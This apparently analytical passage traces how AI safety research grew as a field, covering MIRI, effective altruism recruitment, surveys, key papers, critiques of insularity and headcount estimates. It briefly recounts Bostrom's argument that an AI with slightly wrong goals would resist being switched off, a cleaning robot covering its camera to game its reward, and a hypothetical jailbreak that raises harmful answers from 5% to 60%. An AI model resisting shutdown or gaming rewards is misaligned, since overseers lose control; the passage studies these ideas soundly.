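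Muehlhauser looked fairly closely at bioethics but describes his other investigations as quicker and more impressionistic. He aimed to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement and relied heavily on Teles's book, which he considered perhaps the best of the more than 50 histories he had read or skimmed. He says repeatedly that his impressions may be wrong, particularly about whether boundary work held back cryonics and nanotechnology.

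None of the cases has a control group. Estimating what the Hastings Center added would require comparing bioethics with a similar subject that had similar scandals but no institute. The nearest comparisons, such as American and European bioethics, differ in too many ways. Myers's study is stronger on this point because it covers many calls and compares scientists who applied with those who did not. But it measures small moves by people who already had careers in biomedicine, whereas the founders of bioethics were starting a new field.

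The amounts funders spent are also a poor guide. The John A. Hartford Foundation decided in the early 1980s to concentrate on geriatric medicine, and by 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. That is more than 20 times the upper estimate for early bioethics, before adjusting for inflation. Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the money, although some of the projects were disappointing. Geriatrics was already an established specialty that had to train doctors, nurses and social workers across the country, whereas bioethics needed a few dozen scholars at the right moment.

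Some movements grew with much less help from large donors. Membership of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, rose from 16,500 in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Foundations gave many environmental organisations their first money, but concern about pollution was spreading quickly without them, and they helped with very few of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day in 1970. If one foundation had paid for all the early institutes, it could easily have taken credit for the whole movement.

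A funder could collect better evidence by following up on proposals for centres and fellowships that it narrowly rejected. Some years later, it could check how many of the applicants had found other money and built much the same thing.

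## What drew the first AI alignment researchers

Research on AI alignment began around 2000 with little of the help that bioethics had. No court or hospital wanted advice about machines more intelligent than people, because none existed. The subject offered few jobs for most of the next two decades, and most computer scientists ignored it. Even so, a few hundred people were working on AI safety by 2022. Some had read an argument that convinced them, and others wanted a career that would do as much good as possible. Eminent supporters and new grants later made the subject less risky to work on, and technical papers turned parts of it into problems that machine learning researchers knew how to approach.

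### An argument on the internet

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At first he hoped to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible, but within a few years he decided that it would probably be disastrous unless someone worked out how to make it safe.

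In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines could become far better than humans at achieving goals, and that intelligence alone would not give them humane goals. A machine could achieve almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and no one switched it off. A machine with slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist its makers, who might not get a second attempt. Bostrom's best-known illustration, from 2003, is a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Anyone who accepts every step of this argument has a reason to start work before machines become that capable.

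Yudkowsky and others discussed these ideas on a mailing list called SL4 and later on LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. Its members try to reason more accurately and call themselves rationalists. He also wrote Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers say his writing, including the fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field.

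*How to become an AI safety researcher* is a forum post based on interviews with 11 people about how they entered the field. Three named *Superintelligence* as a strong influence, and three named the writing of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. All 11 knew the effective altruism or rationalist communities, and most were active in at least one of them.

Alex Turner, one of the 11, read the fan fiction in 2016 and *Superintelligence* a year later, while doing a PhD in AI on an unrelated topic. He taught himself mathematics from a MIRI reading guide, got to know safety researchers and won an internship at a new safety centre in Berkeley. He then changed his research topic and supervisor. *Superintelligence* also led Stephen Casper to move from biology to machine learning. Justin Shovelain read SL4 much earlier, in about 2003. He chose university courses that would help him reduce existential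 risk, and gave up a PhD after joining the Singularity Institute's fellowship programme.

Others took years to act on what they had read. A popular blog post convinced Ondrej Bajgar that AI would be enormously important, but he first studied machine learning in general and took a job at IBM. At large AI conferences he gradually came to worry that the field was moving fast and ignoring long-term effects, and he joined a programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford. William Saunders read about these ideas as an undergraduate but took a master's degree and worked at Google for a year and a half before he began safety research.

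John Wentworth was drawn more by curiosity. While working as a data scientist, he became interested in what makes something an agent, though he wasn't thinking about AI at first. In 2018 he left his start-up, and MIRI researchers happened to publish a series on agents, which resembled his own work. The neural network pioneers had reported a similar motive.

These accounts need the same caution as Tsimerman's account of his move to OpenAI. The 11 were not a random sample, and the interviews missed anyone who read the same book and did something else. People also tend to remember a decision as a story. Nate Soares, who later led MIRI, described his essay *On saving the world* as a "rationalist coming-of-age story". People telling such a story need a turning point, and a book is easier to present as one than three years of conversations with friends. Researchers' reasons can also change after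 they join the field. Paul Christiano, an early alignment researcher, told 80,000 Hours that his overall picture of alignment had changed a great deal in six years.

The argument also encouraged some people to build powerful AI. Concern about safety played at least some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports interviews with 17 specialists in 2023 and early 2024. Five of them thought it was probably bad that these companies existed. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong.

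Convincing people that a problem matters does not give them a way to work on it. MIRI started a new research push in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed".

### Moral reasons and career advice

Effective altruists often compare problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). By these criteria, crowding counts against a subject because one more person adds less there. Researchers usually have good reasons to prefer a busy subject, though, since it offers colleagues, journals and jobs.

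This reasoning can produce very large numbers. Suppose someone thinks that a career in AI safety has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. The expected benefit is 8,000 lives, not counting people who might be born later. Longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in such decisions, do count them, which makes the figure much larger. But nobody can measure the one-in-a-million chance used in these calculations. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes an interviewee who described such expected values as "kind of like magic numbers".

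For the AI part of their study, Taillandier and colleagues drew on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, a movement to transform the human condition through technology. They added 15 interviews on AI safety. A graduate student in computer science told them that for a while the arguments had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Thinking about population ethics, which asks how much the welfare of future people should count, convinced him.

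Moral arguments like this affect only one part of a researcher's decision. Effective altruism can lead researchers to give more weight to social benefit, but it doesn't make the problem easier to solve or the career less risky.

That may be one reason it worked best on people who had not yet started a career. Dan Hendrycks read a demanding work of moral philosophy at school. In his first year at university an acquaintance suggested AI, and he chose it over a career in financial trading. Scott Emmons became interested in utilitarianism through a first-year ethics course, and then *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours turned his general interest in research towards AI safety. Ethan Perez was looking for a useful way to apply his mathematics when he read 80,000 Hours' suggestion that machine learning research could do a lot of good.

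80,000 Hours (2014) surveyed its users in early 2014 about how it had affected them. Of the 206 who replied, 63 said it had significantly changed their career plans, and about a third of the changes came only from reading its website. The charity recruited respondents through its own newsletter and social media, so they were probably unusually enthusiastic. The survey was also not specific to AI, and it counted changes of plan, which may never lead to a new job.

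Open Philanthropy ran a more detailed survey in 2020. It invited people whom its staff and advisers expected to do especially valuable work, mostly on the long-term future, including AI safety. The 217 respondents probably spent about three hours each on it, according to Open Philanthropy. The survey asked what had most increased the good they expected to do in the world. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, reports how they divided the credit:

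| What respondents credited | Share among 34 listed items | Share when specific people could also get credit |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Specific people | not included | about 30% |
| Books, blog posts and other content | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Local groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | about 10% |

When respondents could name people they had dealt with directly, they gave those people about twice as much credit as all the books and blog posts together. This makes it less likely that reading was the main influence, even if people mention a book first. But the last column comes from a single question about each respondent's few largest influences. Rose adds that the survey mostly recorded success stories and best captured influences from about 2015 to 2018. The survey also had no separate questions about people who entered AI safety.

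The median respondent was 20 when they first came across these ideas, according to Open Philanthropy, and 27% were 18 or younger. On average, respondents thought 16 would have been the best age for them. Someone that young can change subject before building up expertise that would make switching harder. They also know less about how to judge the argument, and a survey of people who accepted it cannot show how often this lack of knowledge led to a mistake.

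### Eminent supporters and the first large grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers and people worried about long-term risks together at a conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter released that month, which thousands of people signed, asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. An attached list of research priorities included familiar technical subjects, such as proving that software meets its specification and keeping it secure, so a computer scientist could sign the letter without predicting a catastrophe.

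Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped write the list. He had already co-written the leading AI textbook, whose first edition in 1995 raised the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner later had his internship. Russell presented safety as ordinary engineering that AI research ought to include. He is a good example of the high-status insider who, in Frickel and Gross's theory, makes a new intellectual movement more likely to emerge.

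The entrepreneur Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on AI risks. That summer it awarded about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 of the nearly 300 teams that applied. The average of about $190,000 was small for a research grant, but most of these teams needed no laboratory equipment. The number of applications shows that many researchers were willing to connect their work to AI safety for money, but not how many changed what they worked on.

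The conference and the letter clearly influenced at least one important funder. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, explained why he would not recommend a grant to MIRI. He agreed with many of its controversial views, but he knew little about AI, and few of the people who should have known more than he did had endorsed MIRI's mission and its ability to carry it out. According to Taillandier and colleagues, he later said that the open letter and *Superintelligence* had led him to conclude that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so the people at MIRI and Bostrom knew as much about the subject as anyone.

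Karnofsky's account is more reliable than most because he had explained his doubts years before he changed his mind. His reasoning also applies to other neglected fields. Experts' lack of interest in an idea is evidence against it if a mature discipline has examined it, but means little if no such discipline exists. This argument is easy to misuse, because supporters of almost any fringe idea can say that the existing experts are experts in something else, as cryonicists could say of cryobiologists. The open letter made the argument more credible for AI, because some leading computer scientists now agreed that the question deserved research.

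Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2015. From 2016 to 2023 it directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research, including $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and $14 million to MIRI.

Most academics were slower to change their minds. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to convert them to a religion. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he might work on AI safety if he were a better person, but that he would then lose his funding and support fewer students. He was interviewed in 2016 or later, so the 2015 grants had not removed this obstacle for him. Starting a new research programme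 can put several students' futures at risk, which makes it a harder decision for a professor than signing a letter.

### Problems for machine learning researchers

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three colleagues, mostly from Google, OpenAI and universities, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described how a cleaning robot might go wrong. It might knock over a vase because its instructions don't mention vases, or cover its own camera so it can't see any mess. Its owner can't check every job it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new ways to clean. Cleaning methods it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

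*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes problems that can arise without a superintelligent machine, and researchers could test solutions on the systems they already had. The paper also suited AI researchers much better than a book about superintelligence did. Vael Gates, a social scientist, interviewed about 100 of them in 2022 and found that they preferred technical material by machine learning researchers to philosophical material.

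Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential example of such work in 2017. They wanted to train a system to do what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model then learns to give each clip a score, so that the scores predict people's choices:

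chance that a person prefers clip A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If behavior A scores 2 and behavior B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 73%. If people keep choosing B, training raises B's score relative to A's. Meanwhile, a simulated robot learns by trial and error to do whatever scores highly. The researchers taught the robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

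Christiano came to alignment from a related field. He finished a PhD in learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn, in 2017 (Filan, 2021). He then joined OpenAI to work on alignment and eventually ran its language model alignment team. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits him with leading the invention of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies later used to train chatbots.

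Perez was already doing machine learning research when he became more interested in safety. One influence was *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposed having two AI systems argue while a person judges, in the hope that one will expose the other's mistakes. Saunders worked on the same idea before joining OpenAI's alignment team. Hendrycks chose deep learning for his PhD when most of the safety community was focused on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. He then worked on defining and measuring properties such as reliability.

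The examples of Perez and Saunders suggest that technical problems helped people who already had the skills get started, including some who had worried about AI for years. It is harder to tell how many people entered the field because of these problems and would not have done so otherwise, because deep learning was growing quickly at the same time. More people had the right skills each year, and AI companies were starting to hire safety researchers.

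A worry can also change when researchers turn it into a technical problem. *How to become an AI safety researcher* warns that people can lose touch with the difficult problem and work on an easier one that only looks similar. Human feedback also made commercial products better, so a researcher could work on it to make AI safer, to make a chatbot more popular, or both.

### The *First Monday* study

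In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal *First Monday*. An epistemic culture is a group's shared ways of producing and judging knowledge. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the five researchers worked, they argued that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one, and that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. They described four of these practices: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

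Online community-building includes web forums and career advice. The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends their free time reading the forums' research on making the models safer. The same community gives the student the problem, the career plan and much of the reading.

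Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited a journal special issue on AI and power, described effective altruist recruitment as a deliberate "funnel" in an interview for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). Open Philanthropy's survey only partly supports this description. Only 36% of respondents first encountered the ideas with any help from someone they knew, and no one person had introduced more than two respondents. Organisations got most of the credit for what happened later, however, which fits Metcalf's description better.

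People can use forecasts to plan. For example, a student who expects human-level AI in five years has little reason to begin a six-year PhD. But forecasts can depend heavily on who makes them. *Big Picture AI Safety* lists a median forecast of 2047 from a survey of 1,714 AI researchers, compared with 2031 from 154 people on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2032 from 313 on Manifold, a prediction market. The questions were not identical, and the gap does not show which group was right. Still, a community that consults mainly forecasters who already share its concerns may become overconfident.

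Researchers use papers to present the community's concerns in technical terms to companies and universities. Many alignment researchers also publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, people need "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and moderators don't consider a professional job in alignment enough. This can keep the quality of discussion high, but it also lets people who already agree on a lot decide whose work they will discuss.

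Prizes let people try the subject without first getting a job or a grant. The Future Fund (2022), funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI. FTX collapsed that November and the fund closed. The *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* had a similar purpose and awarded $225,000 to six entries in 2023. Other prizes paid for experiments. Perez helped launch one in 2022, with a $250,000 pool, for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones.

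Six winners sharing $225,000 would get $37,500 each on average. If 150 people entered and had equal chances, each could expect $1,500 for what might be several weeks' work. A prize like this mostly suits people who are already interested or have time to spare. It can still bring in outside criticism, and offering it is some evidence that a community is open to changing its mind. But the funder picks the questions and decides which answers are persuasive, so its existing beliefs still strongly influence who wins.

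Ahmed told Hendrix that she began the study because FTX's money seemed likely to give a small, close-knit group much more influence. Some of the money paid for computer science professors to take a break from teaching, and she said they thought of it as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. She also said that members of the group had advised one another on forums not to mention their links to effective altruism. She thinks more disclosure would make it easier to see when some voices are crowding out others. She also thinks speculative risks are taking up time that policymakers could spend on problems with testable solutions.

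The study shows how one community could supply a new field with members, money and standards of evidence at once. It does not compare AI safety with other fields, so it cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. The phage group also had its own course, meetings and agreement about which viruses to study. The contributors to the special issue of *First Monday* reviewed one another's papers too, partly because critical work of this kind was hard to publish elsewhere. Membership is also an unreliable guide to what a researcher believes. Émile Torres, another contributor, said that many people at the leading AI companies either reject the movement's vision of the future or don't know how close they are to it. Ahmed had met people who liked the community but disagreed with some of its ideas.

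### The charge of insularity

Critics inside and outside the field argue that recruiting through one community has narrowed the field's assumptions and cut it off from academia. Eight of the 17 specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought AI safety was too insular. Some wanted closer contact with universities or with people who study present-day harms such as discrimination. Others objected to jargon that puts newcomers off. The interviewer did not ask everyone about the same topics, so the other nine did not necessarily disagree.

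Gillian Hadfield, one of the 17, gave as an example of a narrow assumption the idea that everyone shares a set of "human values" that an AI system could learn. Technical researchers often suppose this, but social scientists would object that norms arise from how people behave towards one another, and that they change. In a forum discussion, a commenter replying to guneyulasturker argued that the field had assumed capable AI would resemble an animal with its own goals, and had therefore neglected other ways of organising AI that might be safer. The commenter suggested searching for work by Eric Drexler, the advocate of molecular nanotechnology, who later wrote about AI.

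Isolation can also waste effort. Researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network reaches its answers, reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream conferences. A group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with ape-language research from 50 years ago. They warned that a close-knit group that expects a result may see it too easily. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy.

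*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers for signs of outside checking. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Navaie concluded that independent checking cannot be common in the field. The test is harsh, because a paper reporting a new result can seldom cite a replication that nobody else has had time to attempt. The pilot also had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers.

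A better test would identify the people who stayed away. Open Philanthropy's respondents reported negative feelings and experiences more often for rationalist organisations and writing than for others. All of them had stayed interested, however, and Rose points out that the survey missed anyone whom the ideas or communities had put off completely. The survey also found that 61% of respondents had attended one of the world's top 15 universities. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received about half of the credit that respondents gave to effective altruism groups. Rose took this as a sign that groups at places such as Princeton and MIT could achieve more. It also suggests that the field recruited mainly where it already had members, although Open Philanthropy's choice of whom to invite probably exaggerates this.

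Defenders reply that universities had left the problem alone. Krueger's and Saphra's descriptions of academic opinion support this, as does the case of the professor who expected to lose his funding. Transformer reports that American government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most nonprofits depend on donors who worry about AI risk. Without effective altruism, the early field might have been much smaller and no more diverse. This explains well why the first researchers came from one community, but it is less convincing as a reason to avoid outside reviewers once computer science departments became interested.

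Another criticism is that the field's early research was too theoretical. Nine of the 17 specialists said this about its arguments. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's approach, saying that there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on when MIRI did much of this work. He now thinks the best research is experimental. MIRI had little chance to answer its critics in *Big Picture AI Safety*, because none of its staff were available for an interview.

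Some of the insularity came from convenience. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a small team, told Transformer that strangers need vetting, while people he already knows are much easier to take on. Holly Elmore, another of the 17 specialists, suspected that rationalists wanted to work only with people who shared their views. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside because both lead to the same people being hired.

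The early researchers had closer ties to universities than this debate can suggest. At least six of the 11 people in *How to become an AI safety researcher* were doing PhDs at the time, at universities including Berkeley, MIT, New York University and Oxford. Many of them accepted the community's arguments but learned their methods in ordinary computer science departments, where they also published some of their work.

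The phage group shows that a narrow community can be productive, but biology also benefited because André Lwoff could study what the group neglected without needing its approval or money. Relying on a single community is riskier in AI safety if the same few donors also fund most of the alternatives.

Effective altruism has since become less central to recruitment. AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses, according to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, so students can now join the field without first joining the movement.

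## How capable models, well-known scientists and paid jobs widened entry into AI safety

AI safety has become a more ordinary career choice, which is partly why researchers can now enter it without joining a movement. Language models became capable enough to experiment on, famous AI scientists warned publicly about the dangers of their own field, and companies, governments and nonprofits offered paid jobs.

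Each change affects a different part of a researcher's decision. In the earlier worked example, a neglected problem offered 4 units of credit and a 0.1 chance of success, for a private return of 0.4, while an established problem offered 1.0. If better models doubled the chance of success, the return would rise to 0.8. If famous supporters raised the credit to 6, it would rise to 0.6. Either change alone leaves the return below 1.0, but together they raise it to 1.2 and the researcher switches. A salary reduces the researcher's risk, because it doesn't depend on solving the problem. The same recruit may therefore have needed all three changes, and evidence that one mattered does not count against the others.

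### Models that anyone could test

MIRI had no capable general-purpose models to study when it did much of its theoretical work. Researchers can now study language models, which respond to ordinary sentences, so it is easy to check whether they refuse a request, flatter the user or explain how to make a weapon. Companies sell access to some models over the internet, and anyone can download others.

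Suppose a PhD student sends a model 200 requests it should refuse, and it answers 10. The student then adds the same misleading text to every request, and the model answers 120. The attack has raised the share of requests answered from 5% to 60%. Other researchers can repeat the test on another model or look for a defence. Like Ames's test for chemical mutagens, the experiment is cheap and quick and produces a number, which also makes it easier to publish.

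Safety papers became much more common at leading conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but safety's share of their papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

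Some of this growth may come from researchers relabelling similar work. Silva also defined safety as research on highly capable systems, and few existed in 2020. But an eightfold rise in two years is too large for wording alone to explain.

Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, were about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or methods for controlling an untrustworthy model. If fear of catastrophe had been the main reason for writing these papers, more of them would probably have addressed it directly. About 94% relied on automated measurements, which machine learning researchers already knew how to make. Myers found that biomedical scientists respond mainly to how close a project is to their past work, and the same may be true of AI safety researchers.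 But specialists in catastrophic risk often publish outside conferences, so Silva's figures understate their work.

### Warnings from leading scientists

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

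Support like this should make it easier for people with less standing to enter the field. A student whose department considers alignment a fringe subject can now point out that two of the field's founders disagree. Frickel and Gross's theory predicts that high-status critics will help a movement in this way, but there is little direct evidence of the effect. A good test would have been to ask hiring committees or doctoral advisers what they thought of safety research before and after the warnings.

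Publication dates do little to show whether capable models or scientists' warnings drew more researchers into AI safety. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after Hinton and Bengio spoke out. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six months before they did, and annual counts cannot separate two events so close together. Safety publications had also been increasing since 2016, according to *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), so the warnings came after the growth had begun.

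By 2026 senior researchers were warning about AI while still working at AI companies. In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and his announcement drew more than 115 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, publicly agreed that the danger was real. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that the more senior employees were, the more worried they generally were (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*,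 2026).

These statements suggest that researchers at the leading companies can now voice such fears without losing their colleagues' respect. They are weaker evidence about universities. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher and blogger, accepted that many employees share Coxon's views but wrote that people at these companies "operate with a religious energy". He took attacks on infrastructure and biological risks seriously but considered complete extinction too unlikely to discuss. A young researcher who talks about extinction may still get this reaction.

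Hinton's warnings may also discourage some people from joining. He told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that machines overtaking humans were a bigger threat than bias and discrimination. Silva objects to this ranking, and found that none of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. People who study how AI systems treat those communities could reasonably conclude that the field has no place for their work.

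*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon resigned and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. It is too early to tell whether this attention will bring in researchers. After *To Err Is Human* was published, commentary on medical errors increased at once, but original research grew more slowly and depended on new funding.

### New organisations and jobs

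The dates when organisations opened separate the causes a little better. Stephen McAleese, who wrote *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, recorded a founding year for every organisation and research group on his lists. Counting a duplicate entry once, the lists contain these new entries:

| Founded | Technical research | Policy, governance and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 3 | 5 |
| 2021–22 | 23 | 6 |
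| 2023–24 | 25 | 18 |

Many new technical AI safety organisations appeared in 2021 and 2022, including Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, and the growth in grants are more plausible causes of this increase than ChatGPT or the warnings of 2023. ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of 2022, too late to have caused much of the increase, and the warnings came afterwards.

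Policy organisations multiplied later, which is more consistent with the warnings having had an effect. But governments were also reacting to ChatGPT, and several of the largest new employers were public bodies. McAleese listed 50 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at the European AI Office, founded in 2024, and 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. A government institute can offer researchers who want to test models a salary and computing power without requiring them to raise grants or work for an AI company.

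The founding dates on McAleese's list are rough. It includes MIRI as a policy organisation founded in 2024, although MIRI dates from 2000 and had only changed its work. The list may also omit small groups that opened earlier and closed before 2025, which would make recent growth look faster than it was. But organisations founded from 2023 onwards account for about 240 of the roughly 620 technical FTEs listed, so new employers clearly contributed to the growth.

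Pay is the hardest cause to isolate because it depends on the others. Companies hire safety researchers partly because their models have become more capable, and governments set up institutes partly because well-known scientists warned them of the danger. Evidence that pay has its own effect could come from a country where the government opened an institute for reasons unrelated to AI progress and researchers then moved into safety faster than elsewhere, but nobody has reported such a case.

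### How large the field is and how fast it has grown

In 2022 McAleese estimated that AI safety had about 300 full-time-equivalent technical workers and 100 non-technical ones. His 2025 estimates were about 600 and 500. Doubling the technical workforce in three years would mean growth of about 26% a year, but the curve he fitted to the technical data rises by only 21% a year.

The two rates come from different data. The 26% comes from comparing totals from two lists, and the later list is longer. The 21% uses only the later list and averages growth since 2010, including a slow decade before 2020. That list applies present staff numbers to past years, so it also misses any growth within organisations.

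The later list can also supply its own figures for 2022, if one adds up the entries that already existed then:

| | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as first estimated | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2022, from the later list | about 400 | about 290 | about 690 |
| 2025 | about 600 | about 500 | about 1,100 |
| Yearly growth from the first estimate | 26% | 71% | 40% |
| Yearly growth within the later list | 14% | 20% | 17% |

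The first estimate for 2022 left out organisations McAleese had not yet found, so it exaggerates later growth. The later list includes people the organisations had not yet hired in 2022, so it understates growth. The true rate for the whole field is probably between 17% and 40% a year. Most of the apparent fivefold rise in non-technical work comes from the longer list.

Commenters pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at CHAI, the Berkeley centre that Russell founded, estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese had listed 10. The same commenter thought the list omitted many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant risks. Apart Research appeared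 twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese agreed that this was a mistake.

Conference papers suggest that the academics missing from the count outnumber the people included by mistake. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) found that recent computer science papers had 4.75 authors on average. If safety papers have the same average, the 1,282 that Silva found for 2025 list about 6,100 authors, counting each person once per paper. To account for all of these, the 600 technical FTEs would have needed about ten papers each, at only ten conferences. Most of the authors are probably machine learning researchers who wrote one or two papers on safety and belong to no organisation on the list.

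The closest thing to a count for 2026 is a rough estimate that covers only AI companies, published that March in Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 25 six months earlier. The two counts probably used different definitions, since OpenAI is unlikely to have hired that many safety staff in half a year. Replacing McAleese's figures for the same companies with Olson's would raise his total from 1,100 to nearly 1,400.

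Other estimates vary just as much. 80,000 Hours once estimated that about 400 people worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000 (*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*). A later figure from the charity, quoted in *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, is "a few thousand people". Some of the increase is presumably real, but the later figure covers anyone whose work focuses on the most important risks from advanced AI, which may be a wider group.

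### Growth compared with the rest of AI

The number of AI safety specialists has grown quickly, but it may have only kept pace with the rest of AI research, or fallen behind it. Li and colleagues found that the number of people posting computer science papers on arXiv, a website for sharing research, nearly doubled from 2021 to 2025. That is about 19% a year, close to McAleese's 21% for AI safety. Over a longer period, the number of authors has grown faster in AI-related subjects than in computer science as a whole. A commenter on McAleese's post noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year.

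Yet safety's share of conference papers rose about thirteenfold from 2020 to 2025. Both findings can be true if organisations devoted to safety grew about as fast as AI research did, while many researchers elsewhere began to write about safety. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer science generally. About three quarters of the people posting on arXiv for the first time had already published elsewhere, so someone counted as new may have years of research experience.

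The field is small by any of these estimates. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were building AI systems in March 2026, not counting those who only use AI in other jobs. McAleese's worldwide total of 600 technical safety FTEs is just over one for every thousand of these US workers. Even if he missed four out of five, the ratio would be about six per thousand.

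### The dispute over safety jobs at AI companies

Many of the best-paid safety jobs are at the companies that build the most powerful models. Critics argue that these companies hire people who worry about AI and give them work that speeds up its development. A safety researcher may help make a chatbot more reliable and so more profitable, as happened with training from human feedback. An engineer may join to work on safety and later move to a team that trains larger models. Having safety staff can also make a company look responsible, which may help it avoid stricter laws and attract other idealistic recruits.

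Some evidence suggests that a reputation for safety helps companies recruit. Lazzaro (2024) reported that distrust of OpenAI's leadership might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that an OpenAI investor said the heads of AI companies must put safety first to keep their best scientists. These are opinions, but if they are right, concern about safety also helps staff the teams that make AI more powerful.

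People who defend these jobs reply that useful research needs access to the newest models. Outsiders usually cannot see a company's unreleased models, change how it trains them or use as much computing power. Tsimerman gave a similar reason for joining OpenAI.

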